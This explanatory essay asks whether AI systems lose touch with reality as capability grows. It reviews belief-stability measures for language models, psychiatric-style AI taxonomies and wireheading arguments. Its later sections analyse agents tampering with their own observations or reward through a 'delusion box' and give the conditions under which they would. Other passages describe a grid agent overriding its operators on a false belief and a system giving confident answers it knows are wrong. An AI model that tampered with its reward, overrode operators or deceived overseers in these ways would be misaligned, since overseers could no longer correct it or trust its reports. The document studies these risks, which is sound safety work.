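# Is there a level of capability past which an AI system loses its grip on reality? What the claim means and how it could be measured

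## The claim and what it leaves undefined

An AI system acts on beliefs about the world, such as which files are on a disk, what a user wants, and what will happen if it sends an email. Some people worry that above some level of capability, AI systems stop holding beliefs that reliably fit the evidence and the world. In this claim, "capability" means how well a system performs across a stated range of tasks. What the system supposedly loses is called "epistemic stability", the continued ability to hold beliefs that fit the evidence and the world ("epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief).

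This claim has no standard definition. Philosophers and computer scientists have defined some of its parts, but their definitions conflict, and other writers use nearly the same words about society rather than machines. The claim also contradicts the reasonable default expectation that a more capable system gets more things right.

### The systems and the vocabulary

Most of the discussion concerns language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train these models rather than writing their rules by hand. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers feed a network enormous numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the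 model, often by reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs they want and penalise those they don't. The reward can come from human raters, or from an automatic check on tasks with a verifiable answer, such as maths and programming.

A reasoning model uses extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. An agent is a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight, for instance by running code or sending messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, because actions directly affect the systems an agent connects to. An agent that acts on a false belief can delete a database, whereas a chatbot with a false belief will usually just say something false.

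People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1; a forecaster who thinks rain very likely might have a credence of 0.9 in it. Whether language models have beliefs is contested, and *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) calls unified criteria for them underdeveloped. To start, it is enough to say that a model believes a claim if it affirms the claim when asked in many different ways and relies on it when it acts.

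### The claim in symbols

Write $C(m)$ for the capability of a system $m$, $S(m)$ for its epistemic stability, and $s_{\min}$ for the lowest acceptable level of stability. The claim is then

$$\exists\, c^* \;\; \forall m: \quad C(m) > c^* \;\Rightarrow\; S(m) < s_{\min}$$

In words: there is a level $c^*$ such that every system with capability above $c^*$ has epistemic stability below the acceptable minimum.

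Taken literally, the claim is too easy to satisfy. It holds if $c^*$ is higher than the capability of any system anyone will ever build, because it then applies to no system. It also holds for any $c^*$ if $s_{\min}$ is so strict that every system fails. A version worth testing must add that developers can build systems above $c^*$, and that systems somewhat below $c^*$ mostly meet the standard.

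In another respect the formula is too strong, because it covers "every system" and a single very capable, stable system would refute it. Most people who have this worry would presumably accept a weaker claim, such as one about "most systems built by present methods".

Even with those repairs, the claim leaves five things undefined: the capability scale $C$, the property $S$, the kind of threshold $c^*$ is, the measurement conditions, and the causal link between capability and stability.

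### Filling the blanks

The formula treats capability as one number, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current abilities as "jagged", meaning that systems excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives an example with two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025. On a well-known mathematics competition, o4-mini scored 99.5%, slightly ahead of o3. On one of the paper's own tasks, which asks for proofs that a machine can check, o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%. Which model is more capable, and which would be closer to $c^*$, depends on the tasks.

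The claim also leaves open whether capability means best or typical performance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions. Systems rarely work under such conditions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that pre-release tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice. A system could therefore be above $c^*$ at its best but below it most of the time.

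The property $S$ has at least as many candidates. In philosophy, Das (2016) argues in the thesis *Epistemic stability* that a belief amounts to knowledge only if misleading evidence couldn't easily have dislodged it, and that a rational belief must survive reflection on how well supported it is. For language models, Arkoudas and Batzoglou measure whether a model's judgements in one task agree with its judgements in another, while Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure how well a belief holds up alongside other claims the model does not reject. Both methods test a model's agreement with itself, which is far from what the worried person has in mind, since a model could be wrong about everything in a perfectly consistent way and still do well on both. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also say that their measure depends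 on which sets of judgements one compares, and that they see no universally correct choice.

Benchmarks mostly reward right answers. If $S$ just means getting right answers on the same tasks, then high capability with low stability is close to a contradiction, and the claim is false by definition. The claim only becomes interesting when $S$ covers matters that the capability scale does not, such as whether the system is in a test or in real use, who is giving it instructions, what its own earlier actions did, and questions whose answers nobody can check quickly. Anyone who makes the claim therefore needs to say which beliefs go wrong while task performance stays high.

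The threshold $c^*$ could be a cut-off, a level that somebody judges unacceptable even though nothing changes suddenly there. A slow, smooth decline in $S$ would eventually cross it. The threshold could also be a tipping point, where a system shifts into another state and reversing the cause by the same amount does not bring it back. People who talk of AI "losing its grip" seem to picture something closer to a tipping point, though the formula fits both equally well.

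What a model accepts as true can depend on the conditions it is working under. In the middle of a long proof, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 claimed that a statement A15 follows from "A16 or A15". It doesn't, because "A16 or A15" is also true when only A16 is. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked the same model about that single step, it rejected the step every time and supplied the counterexample. They then tested nine leading models on 928 faulty steps, one from each proof that contained a logical error. The models identified every step as an error and rated most of the errors trivial. So whether GPT-5.2 seems to believe that A15 follows depends on whether it is asked about the step alone or is in the middle of a proof. Any figure for $S$ needs to be reported with the task, the length of the run and the tools available, since a model with a proof checker or a search engine can check or look up what another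 has to get right unaided.

Finally, the formula doesn't specify why stability would fall as capability rises. If more capable systems do turn out to be less stable, capability itself might be the cause. But a training method that raises test scores might separately damage a model's beliefs, in which case a different method would give the capability without the damage. Or people might give stronger systems longer and harder tasks, on which any system would make mistakes more often. These explanations call for different responses, because making systems more capable inevitably makes them less stable only if capability itself is the cause.

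*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related claim that is gradual and has no threshold. It uses the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of checking whether something is true, and argues that the mismatch becomes more dangerous as generative systems improve. This argument doesn't require $S$ to fall, because the danger would also grow if people relied on the systems more while the share of unchecked claims stayed constant. The paper also holds that the condition persists when the answers are accurate, so rising accuracy would not be evidence against the argument, though it would be evidence against most readings of the claim about $c^*$.

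### Breakdown in a system and breakdown in society

Much of the writing that sounds like this claim is about people and institutions. *Epistemic Destabilization* (Singh, 2025) describes a failure of the systems societies use to validate knowledge. According to Singh, AI produces more claims than anyone can verify, AI-generated material builds on earlier AI-generated material and drifts away from its empirical sources, and the reviewers and institutions that should catch the errors wear out. Singh proposes four measurable signals of collapse and tests that could falsify the account, but analyses no new data.

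Peer review could break down without any AI system losing touch with reality, and the reverse could also happen, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Models could be perfectly calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims they hold at 80% confidence are true, and still overwhelm every journal with submissions. One company's internal system could also develop a badly wrong picture of its situation while peer review carried on as usual.

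*The enrichment paradox* (2026) is easier to confuse with the claim because it has the same mathematical form and specifies most of what the claim leaves undefined. In its model of a society, human capability $H$ depends on AI capability $K$. $H$ stays above 0.80 while $K$ is below 0.80. The paper defines the threshold as the point where $H$ falls fastest, around $K^* \approx 0.85$. The model describes human skill collapsing as people come to depend on AI, and doesn't involve the AI's own beliefs.

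The figure comes from a model with assumed settings, such as AI being able to do roughly 70% of cognitive tasks in professional fields, and not from measurements of an actual society. The model is still a useful warning about thresholds, because its critical level depends on how it is run, even though its terms are fully defined. In the averaged version, the state in which people keep their skills loses stability smoothly at $K = 1$. In the version that simulates individuals, random fluctuations push people into dependence earlier.

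AI companies' safety policies also contain capability thresholds, but those mark when a system could do something dangerous, such as automating AI research, and don't measure whether its beliefs are true.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) uses "epistemic collapse" for a confusion shared by humans and language models, in which a guess or an inference is treated as fact. This definition is at least partly about the AI system. But the paper presents the confusion as a feature of language models in general and gives no level of capability at which it sets in. It also describes its proposed signals of instability in models as hypothesised, not validated.

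### Why it would matter

An AI system could cause a catastrophe if it is capable enough to act at scale but misunderstands the world. AI safety researchers most often discuss a different route to catastrophe, in which a system understands its situation but pursues bad goals.

The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, in which it doesn't realise it is causing harm. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. The paper rates severe harm from mistakes as significantly less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment, and sets it aside, because mistakes involve no adversary and so ordinary safety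 engineering, especially testing, should work about as well on AI mistakes as it has on human ones. The first of the four remedies it lists for mistakes is to improve AI capabilities.

This is a sensible argument if stability rises with capability, or at least holds steady. But if stability falls past $c^*$, as the claim holds, the first remedy would make things worse. Testing would also be less useful, because tests on systems below $c^*$ would find nothing alarming. Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not jump when inputs such as computing power grow gradually, which lets developers learn from each generation of systems before the next. But stability $S$ can drop suddenly even when capability $C$ rises smoothly.

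Shah and colleagues also limit their category of mistakes to short sequences of outputs that directly cause harm. Suppose a grid agent wrongly becomes convinced that attackers control several substations. It isolates the substations and ignores the operators who object, since it thinks they may be the attackers. Each step is competent given the false belief, but the agent looks hostile from outside. This case doesn't fit neatly under either mistakes or misalignment. Shah and colleagues use a very broad notion of knowing, under which a system that training has taught to "honestly believe" some harmful action is good still counts as misaligned, so some cases of this kind would count as misalignment.

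The distinction still has practical consequences. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that gives confident answers it knows are incorrect, but that survive human scrutiny. Because such a system represents the truth internally, a method for reading its internal states might in principle recover it. A system that has lost its grip on reality may give the same answers and believe them. A lie detector would not detect a lie, and presenting the system with the facts would help only if it still responded to evidence.

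One can object that a badly deluded system would be too incompetent to do much damage. The closest published work to the claim, Corabi's *Superintelligent AI and Skepticism*, makes a similar argument. It suggests that a superintelligent AI might get stuck in sceptical doubts that its intelligence cannot resolve. Humans act despite such doubts because of quirks of their psychology. An AI without those quirks might be paralysed, which Corabi considers a reason to think it may not destroy us. (Corabi presented the idea again in a 2025 talk, "A Collapsing Superintelligent AI?", according to Closer To Truth's *Joseph Corabi on Whether Superintelligent AI Could Defeat Itself*.) The argument depends on the doubt affecting everything the system does. If the problem were confined to a few beliefs, such as who is giving the orders or whether the power grid in front of it is real, the system could still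 plan and write code as well as ever.

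## What epistemic stability could mean

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's servers believes that last night's backup finished. Accuracy concerns whether the belief is true, calibration whether the agent is usually right when it is this confident, coherence whether the belief fits with everything else the agent believes, and belief stability whether the belief would survive if the agent considered other possibilities. These are the four most obvious candidates for the property $S$ that supposedly breaks down. A system can do well on some of them and very badly on others.

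### Four candidates

Accuracy is the share of a system's beliefs that are true. If $B$ is the set of claims it believes, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of true claims in } B}{\text{number of claims in } B}$$

An agent's accuracy depends heavily on which beliefs one counts. An agent with 9,999 true beliefs about file sizes and one false belief about who is giving it orders is 99.99% accurate.

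Calibration compares confidence with results. Write $c(P)$ for the system's credence in a claim $P$. The system is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$ that it uses,

$$\Pr(P \text{ is true} \mid c(P) = p) = p$$

Calibration is a property of a large collection of claims, so a single belief can't be well calibrated. A model's guessing rate is a cruder indicator of whether it can identify gaps in its knowledge. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either answers wrongly or declines to answer.

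A set of all-or-nothing beliefs is coherent if the beliefs could all be true together, and a set of credences is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. An agent that is 80% sure the backup finished and 40% sure it didn't is incoherent, because the two figures should add up to 100%. Anyone can check this without looking at the server, which is also why coherence guarantees so little about the server. (Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts, is a different thing despite the name.)

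Belief stability is the degree to which a belief survives when the system takes into account other claims it does not reject. This definition comes from a philosophical theory about a rather different problem.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

The Lockean thesis is one answer to how all-or-nothing belief relates to credence, the probability an agent assigns to a claim. According to the thesis, an agent believes a claim if and only if that probability is above some threshold $\theta$. Douven and Rott's *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs* lists proposals for $\theta$ ranging from 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, to 0.99. Some legal scholars recommend 0.9 for "beyond reasonable doubt", although judges tend to convict at around 0.8.

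Any threshold below 1 leads to the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose, while being certain that one of them will win. These beliefs can't all be true. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) notes that anyone who accepts the Lockean thesis has to give up the general requirement that beliefs be consistent and include their own logical consequences.

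The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's solution is to demand more of a belief than high probability. The probability must also stay high on the supposition of anything the agent does not disbelieve. Writing $\mathrm{Bel}$ for the agent's set of beliefs, Douven and Rott state the condition as

$$P \in \mathrm{Bel} \iff \Pr(P \mid x) > \theta \;\text{ for every } x \text{ with } \neg x \notin \mathrm{Bel} \text{ and } \Pr(x) > 0$$

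If the agent in the lottery supposes that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins, its probability that ticket 1 loses drops from 0.99 to 0.5. It has no grounds for ruling this supposition out, so on Leitgeb's account it doesn't believe that ticket 1 will lose, but only considers it highly probable. Leitgeb calls this account the Humean thesis. Wu explains in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) that, for Hume, firmness and steadiness are among the features that distinguish believing something from merely supposing it.

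The set $\mathrm{Bel}$ appears on both sides of the definition, so whether one belief passes depends on what else the agent believes. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. (Leitgeb's *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* defines stability for any threshold from one half upwards.) Suppose also that the agent gives probability 0.60 to the backup having finished, 0.20 to its having stopped partway and 0.20 to its never having started. The probability that the backup at least started is then 0.80, but the agent still can't believe that it did. The agent hasn't ruled out that the backup failed to finish, and if it failed to finish, the probability that it started is only 0.5.

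If the three figures are instead 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, supposing that the backup failed to finish still lowers the probability that it started to 0.5. But the agent can now believe that the backup finished, and if it does, it rejects that supposition. The supposition then no longer counts, so the belief that the backup started passes. Accepted beliefs can protect each other in this way, which matters a great deal for delusions.

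Leitgeb's condition is hard to meet. Douven and Rott report Rott's calculations of how often a randomly drawn probability distribution over four possibilities allows at least one belief short of certainty. At a threshold of 0.9, 78% of distributions do so under the Lockean thesis and 16% under Leitgeb's condition. At 0.99, the figures are 12% and 1.4%. They show how much a test excludes when a single bad supposition is enough to fail it, but not how much a person or a model could believe, because real agents don't have random credences. Evidence tends to concentrate probability on a few possibilities.

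*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) points out that, despite the word "stable", Leitgeb's constraints relate probabilities at a single time. A belief can meet them on Monday and be gone by Tuesday because the agent has learned something it had ruled out. The paper rejects the idea that rational belief should be stable in anything like Leitgeb's way, and also finds his constraints on what an agent can believe at one time implausible. One can still use his condition to describe an agent's beliefs without accepting that rational beliefs have to meet it.

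### A graded measure

In their September 2026 paper, Dies and colleagues turn Leitgeb's yes-or-no test into a score. Let $X$ be everything the model does not disbelieve, which includes both its beliefs and the claims on which it suspends judgement. The graded stability of a belief $P$ is the fraction of the other claims in $X$ on which the belief stays above the threshold $t$:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{|\{x \in X \setminus \{P\} : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}|}{|X \setminus \{P\}|}$$

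Suppose the threshold is 0.7, $P$ is the claim that last night's backup finished, and the agent has four other claims that it doesn't reject. Given that the log contains no errors, the probability of $P$ is 0.95. Given that the office was closed, it is 0.90, and given that the server restarted this morning, 0.88. Given that the disk was full by midnight, it is 0.60. Three of the four values are above 0.7, so

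$$\gamma(P) = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

Leitgeb's original test would simply fail this belief. The score keeps the information that it holds up against most things.

However, the score gives every supposition the same weight. If the agent's belief system also includes six claims about the weather, none of which affects the backup, then nine of ten values are above the threshold and $\gamma(P)$ rises to 0.90, even though the full disk is as much of a problem as before. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would define different notions of stability. Any comparison between two models has to use the same list of claims.

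### How a probe reads beliefs

Calculating $\gamma$ requires the model's probabilities, including conditional probabilities. Asking the model for them is unreliable because its answers change with the wording of the question. Dies and colleagues instead used probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input.

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every piece of text. Dies and colleagues fed the models thousands of statements labeled "true" ("The city of Surat is located in India"), "false" or "neither". The "neither" statements were about invented things ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They trained a probe to predict the label from the numbers, then used a separate batch of statements to convert its raw scores into probabilities and to pick the layer where the probe worked best. Finally,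 they applied the probe to new statements about places, drugs and words.

For each new statement, the probe outputs probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither", which add up to 1. The statement counts as one of the model's beliefs if "true" has the highest probability, as a disbelief if "false" does, and as suspended judgement if "neither" does. The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs in that domain.

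With three options, the most likely one can have a probability only slightly above a third. The thresholds in the experiment ranged from 0.357 to 0.557, far below most values that philosophers have proposed. For Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, a belief about a drug still counted as surviving when the probe gave it a 36% probability of being true.

To estimate the conditional probabilities, Dies and colleagues trained another probe on sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$". The correct label for the whole sentence is the label of $P$ if $x$ is true or neither, and "neither" if $x$ is false. They applied this probe to almost 30 million pairs of claims.

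The probe is trained on labels that reflect what is true, which limits what it could reveal about a deluded system. For facts about capitals and countries that a model has read about many times, the model's beliefs mostly match the truth, so a probe that detects one will probably detect the other. But suppose a model is badly wrong about who is giving it instructions. A probe trained on correct labels about that subject would learn whatever predicts the right answer, which may not be what the model acts on. Dies and colleagues treat the probe's outputs as estimates of the model's credences, not as direct observations of them.

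### What the experiment found

The experiment covered 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The statements were about which country a city is in, what a drug treats, or what a word means.

| | City locations | Medical indications | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stability (median across models) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
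| Variation in stability that belief probability leaves unexplained | 54% | 61% | 53% |
| Models whose less stable beliefs moved more under challenge | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Median difference in movement | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

The unexplained variation shows that two beliefs can have the same probability but very different stability, so stability is distinct from confidence. At least some of the variation is systematic, since the same claims tended to be unusually fragile across models, although the correlations were modest (medians between 0.23 and 0.31). Some of this agreement could come from the statements or the method, because all the models were tested on the same statements with the same kind of probe.

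A score as low as 0.71 probably reflects the effect of irrelevant sentences, either on the model or on the probe. Most pairs of claims in the experiment are unrelated. For example, whether one drug treats insomnia doesn't depend on whether another treats pneumonia. An agent that followed the rules of probability wouldn't change its credence in one claim when supposing an unrelated one, so nearly all of its beliefs would score close to 1.

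Dies and colleagues also estimated the conditional probabilities from sentences of the form "x and P", which moved most scores close to 1 in all three domains. The two methods gave largely similar rankings of beliefs by stability, but different scores. A score like this can't support a claim about a minimum level $s_{\min}$, because the same model could pass with one method and fail with the other.

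The same experiment offers a rough measure of coherence. The three readings, for $P$, for $x$ and for "Given x, P", are coherent if a single set of probabilities could produce them all. In every model and domain, at most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent. But the readings typically needed only small corrections to become coherent, about 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words.

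To see whether $\gamma$ predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true and then objected three times, with remarks such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each objection, they recorded how far the probability of the model's first answer had moved. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain.

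That result is less decisive than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations, was entirely positive in 11 and was entirely negative in one. The typical difference was one to three percentage points. The measure of movement includes shifts towards the original answer, so a model that became more confident when challenged would also count as having moved. There seems to be a real but weak connection between $\gamma$ and behaviour.

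An earlier experiment in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* produced much larger effects by changing what the model read first. The researchers placed 100 statements about invented things before a question asking whether a statement about the real world was true, false or neither. The 21 models often stopped affirming more than half of the true statements they had previously affirmed. Statements from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, generally had a smaller effect than newly made-up ones. Some of this may be reasonable, since a page of nonsense suggests that the question isn't about the real world. Even so, a system that gives up that many true beliefs for that reason is not very stable in any ordinary sense.

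Stability did not vary consistently with model size. In the medical domain, some of the smallest models were clearly less stable than larger ones from the same family. This pattern was largely absent for word definitions, and models of the same size could differ a lot. Stability was more consistently associated with further training to follow instructions. Models with this training were more stable than the corresponding base models in 28 of 36 comparisons. Dies and colleagues conclude that stability is not a general property that simply increases with capability.

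These results also show no sign that stability falls as models grow. But parameter count is only a rough proxy for capability, and all 12 models came out between February 2024 and March 2025. The best systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so a threshold $c^*$ above the tested range would not have shown up.

### Three hard cases

To decide whether any of the four candidates is the right thing to measure, it helps to consider people whose contact with reality is easy to judge, because a better probe would not settle the question.

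A man might believe that his neighbours are plotting against him. If a neighbour is friendly, he concludes that the friendliness is a cover. If the police find nothing, he concludes that they are involved. His beliefs are coherent. His accuracy may be quite good overall, because he is right about train times, his colleagues' names and thousands of other ordinary matters. He is badly calibrated about the plot, where he holds dozens of false claims with near certainty, but this too could go unnoticed in an average over all his beliefs.

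His belief stability is close to perfect. He has an explanation for each fact he accepts, so the plot stays as probable as before. He rejects the facts that would damage the belief, so they drop out of the calculation, just as the agent in the backup example no longer had to consider that the backup had failed to finish. Dies and colleagues write that an incorrect judgement that resists all counterevidence would be highly stable without being reliable, and they advise against treating $\gamma$ as a score to optimise.

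A person in good contact with reality can look unstable. Suppose a scientist has worked for years with a theory that supports a hundred more specific beliefs, and a new instrument produces readings that the theory rules out. She checks the instrument, repeats the measurements, and gives up the theory along with eighty of the hundred beliefs. Someone who measured stability as the persistence of beliefs over time would rate her as highly unstable, although she was right to change her mind.

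Leitgeb's test gives a less obvious result in her case. If she had previously ruled out such readings, her old beliefs could have passed until the moment she saw them, and her new ones could pass soon afterwards. Calibration is also hard to judge. If she held each of her hundred beliefs at 90%, having eighty turn out false suggests poor calibration. But all eighty depended on a single theory, so this is closer to losing one bet than eighty, and a well-calibrated person should lose some bets at 90%. She remained able to respond to evidence throughout, and the general notion of epistemic stability refers to this ability rather than to the survival of particular beliefs.

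Finally, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and coherent while knowing nothing about any individual question. If she gets a long list of yes/no questions, exactly half of which will turn out to be "yes", and answers 50% to each, she is perfectly calibrated because half of the things she holds at 50% are true. She is also coherent as long as she gives 50% to each "no". Accuracy and belief stability are undefined for her because she has no beliefs in the all-or-nothing sense.

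A scoring rule that rewards information as well as calibration would catch her. The Brier score, for instance, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and lower is better. She scores $0.5^2 = 0.25$. A colleague who answers 90% or 10% and is right nine times out of ten is just as well calibrated, but scores

$$0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$$

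### Stability without grounding

Unlike the scientist, the man with the plot and the forecaster would give the same answers if the world were different. The man would still believe in the plot even if the neighbours were harmless, and the forecaster would still say 50% even if every "yes" became a "no". Their beliefs lack grounding, meaning that they don't depend on how the world is.

Where an experimenter can control the facts, there is a simple way to express this. Make a claim $P$ true in some runs and false in others, give the system a fair chance to find out, and compare:

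$$G(P) = \Pr(\text{believes } P \mid P \text{ made true}) - \Pr(\text{believes } P \mid P \text{ made false})$$

An agent that checks the logs might believe that the backup finished in 98% of the runs where it did and in 3% of the runs where it didn't, which gives $G = 0.95$. The man with the plot scores $1 - 1 = 0$. The agent must have a fair chance to find out, since anyone locked in a windowless room would score 0 on questions about the weather. Experimenters also can't control many facts, such as past events.

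Grounding can be missing even when all four candidates look fine. Suppose backups fail on 1% of nights, and an agent never looks at the logs but is always 99% confident that last night's backup finished. It is right 99% of the time, perfectly calibrated and coherent, and none of its other beliefs give it reason to doubt. But it believes the same thing on the nights when the backup fails. The 99% figure does depend on the world, through the record of past backups, but the agent's belief about last night doesn't depend on whether that night's backup finished.

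For a language model, this dependence often runs through other people's writing. Wu observes that a model which learns about external events only from text has its evidence through reports and not firsthand. If the reports are wrong, a model that follows them perfectly will be wrong as well. (Wu uses "experiential grounding" for something different, the way a learner first acquires a concept such as causation. A system could have acquired its concepts perfectly well and still hold beliefs that no longer respond to evidence.)

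So a belief can have either stability or grounding without the other. The scientist loses many beliefs because they are grounded, and the man with the plot keeps his because they are not. The claim that AI systems lose their grip on reality past some level of capability requires only that grounding fail, and its more worrying version requires beliefs to stay fairly stable. A system whose beliefs changed with every irrelevant sentence would have trouble finishing a long task, so that kind of instability is hard to combine with great capability. Firm, coherent but ungrounded beliefs about a single subject would be much less of a handicap.

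This also means that a falling $\gamma$ would be weak evidence for the claim, and a high or rising $\gamma$ would be no evidence against it. A more useful test would be to change the relevant facts and check whether the system's beliefs change with them, on subjects where its task performance shows no sign of a problem.

### Classification by analogy with psychiatry

Psychiatrists usually diagnose delusions by their symptoms, and some researchers have tried to describe AI failures the same way. Watson and Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) sorts 32 dysfunctions into seven groups, and several of the dysfunctions resemble a loss of contact with reality. In "Transliminal Simulation Leakage" a system mistakes fiction for fact, in "Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection" it builds conspiracy-like stories out of random data, and in "Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome" the system and a user reinforce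 each other's delusions. The paper states that its psychiatric language is an analogy and doesn't imply that machines have mental illnesses.

Such a list can help people notice patterns and describe them in the same words. Watson and Hessami tested this in a small pilot, in which 12 people read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose the best of three diagnoses for each. On average, they chose the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. With 12 people and three options, the most popular answer always gets at least a third of the votes, and usually more even if everyone guesses, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. One pair of self-described experts scored 0.70 on kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

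Agreement about labels doesn't show that the labels describe real conditions. The paper defines a dysfunction as a persistent pattern that goes beyond simple bugs. Yet its 20 incidents include a caching error that briefly let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and the faulty trading code that cost Knight Capital 440 million dollars in 45 minutes in 2012. The diagnostic form covers both, although neither has much to do with what a system believes.

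A classification also lacks most of what a measure needs. It has no scale on which one model could have twice as much "Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection" as another, and no rate of occurrence, since a collection of reported incidents leaves out the occasions on which nothing went wrong. *Psychopathia Machinalis* says that these dysfunctions scale with capability, and it predicts that systems with more autonomy will be prone to more complex ones. But its categories come from literature and case reports, not quantitative experiments, so it can't show whether more capable systems are more prone to the dysfunctions or whether people simply give those systems more opportunities to go wrong.

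## How greater ability could weaken contact with reality

Two theoretical arguments, each from a 2011 paper, give reasons a more capable AI system might lose touch with reality. In one, the system learns to control its own evidence. In the other, it adopts better concepts than the ones its designers used to state its goal. Neither argument is specifically about language models.

### Control over one's own evidence

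An agent that judges its success by what its sensors report can succeed either by changing the world so that the sensors report something good or by tampering with the sensors. AI researchers call such tampering wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats neglected to eat because they kept pressing a bar that sent current into their brains' pleasure centres.

The argument that capable agents will tamper, and lose touch with reality as a result, has four premises:

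1. The agent's goal concerns its observations, such as the reward it receives, and not the world behind them.
2. A sufficiently capable agent can find a way to control those observations.
3. Controlling them pays better than doing the task.
4. An agent that controls its own observations no longer knows what the world is like.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses a hypothetical "delusion box" to model the tampering. The box lets an agent replace its observations with ones it chooses. Everything the agent sees passes through the box, which leaves it unaltered until the agent changes the box's program.

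Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it, so the results describe a limit that real agents might approach. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments, not theorems.

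### Which agents would use the box

A reward-maximising agent can program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. At first it doesn't know whether such a box exists. Let $P$ be its probability that one does, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest behaviour. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Honest behaviour is worth at most $\bar r$ if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, when

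$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.7 on average by honest work will therefore use the box once it is 77% sure that the box exists. It can become that sure by exploring its surroundings.

Suppose instead that the agent has a goal it can reach once, and that each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. The agent relies on its observations to judge whether it has reached the goal. If honest work takes ten steps and using the box to fake those observations takes three, the box is worth trying once its probability of working exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%.

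An agent whose goal is to predict its next observation correctly has an even simpler use for the box. It keeps making errors when it observes the real world, so it programs the box to show something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and then makes no more mistakes.

The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible. It wrote the box's program itself, so it learns nothing from the output about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent won't use the box consistently, though it might try it. Their argument covers only a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, but they expect the learning version to act similarly.

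All four agents have goals about their observations, so such a goal isn't enough to produce tampering. Whether an agent tampers depends on whether an observation it made up counts as a success.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser pursues reward because they wrote reward into its utility function. Developers of neural networks, by contrast, use reward to adjust the network during training, and the trained network may end up pursuing something other than reward.

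Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this difference undermines the usual account of wireheading. The paper's central claim is that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above everything else. Reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and if a network gets reward for solving mazes, that thinking may be about mazes. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes the central claim and endorses a narrower form of it.

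Turner does describe one path to wireheading. Suppose someone eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be. The reward then strengthens thoughts about reward along with thoughts about pizza. With enough repetition, the person starts to act for the sake of reward.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, defend the premise for agents that use reward as information about their goal. People send the agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and leave the agent to work out what. One hypothesis is that they liked the state of the world, and another is that sending the reward itself satisfied them. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because every reward the agent has received fits it too.

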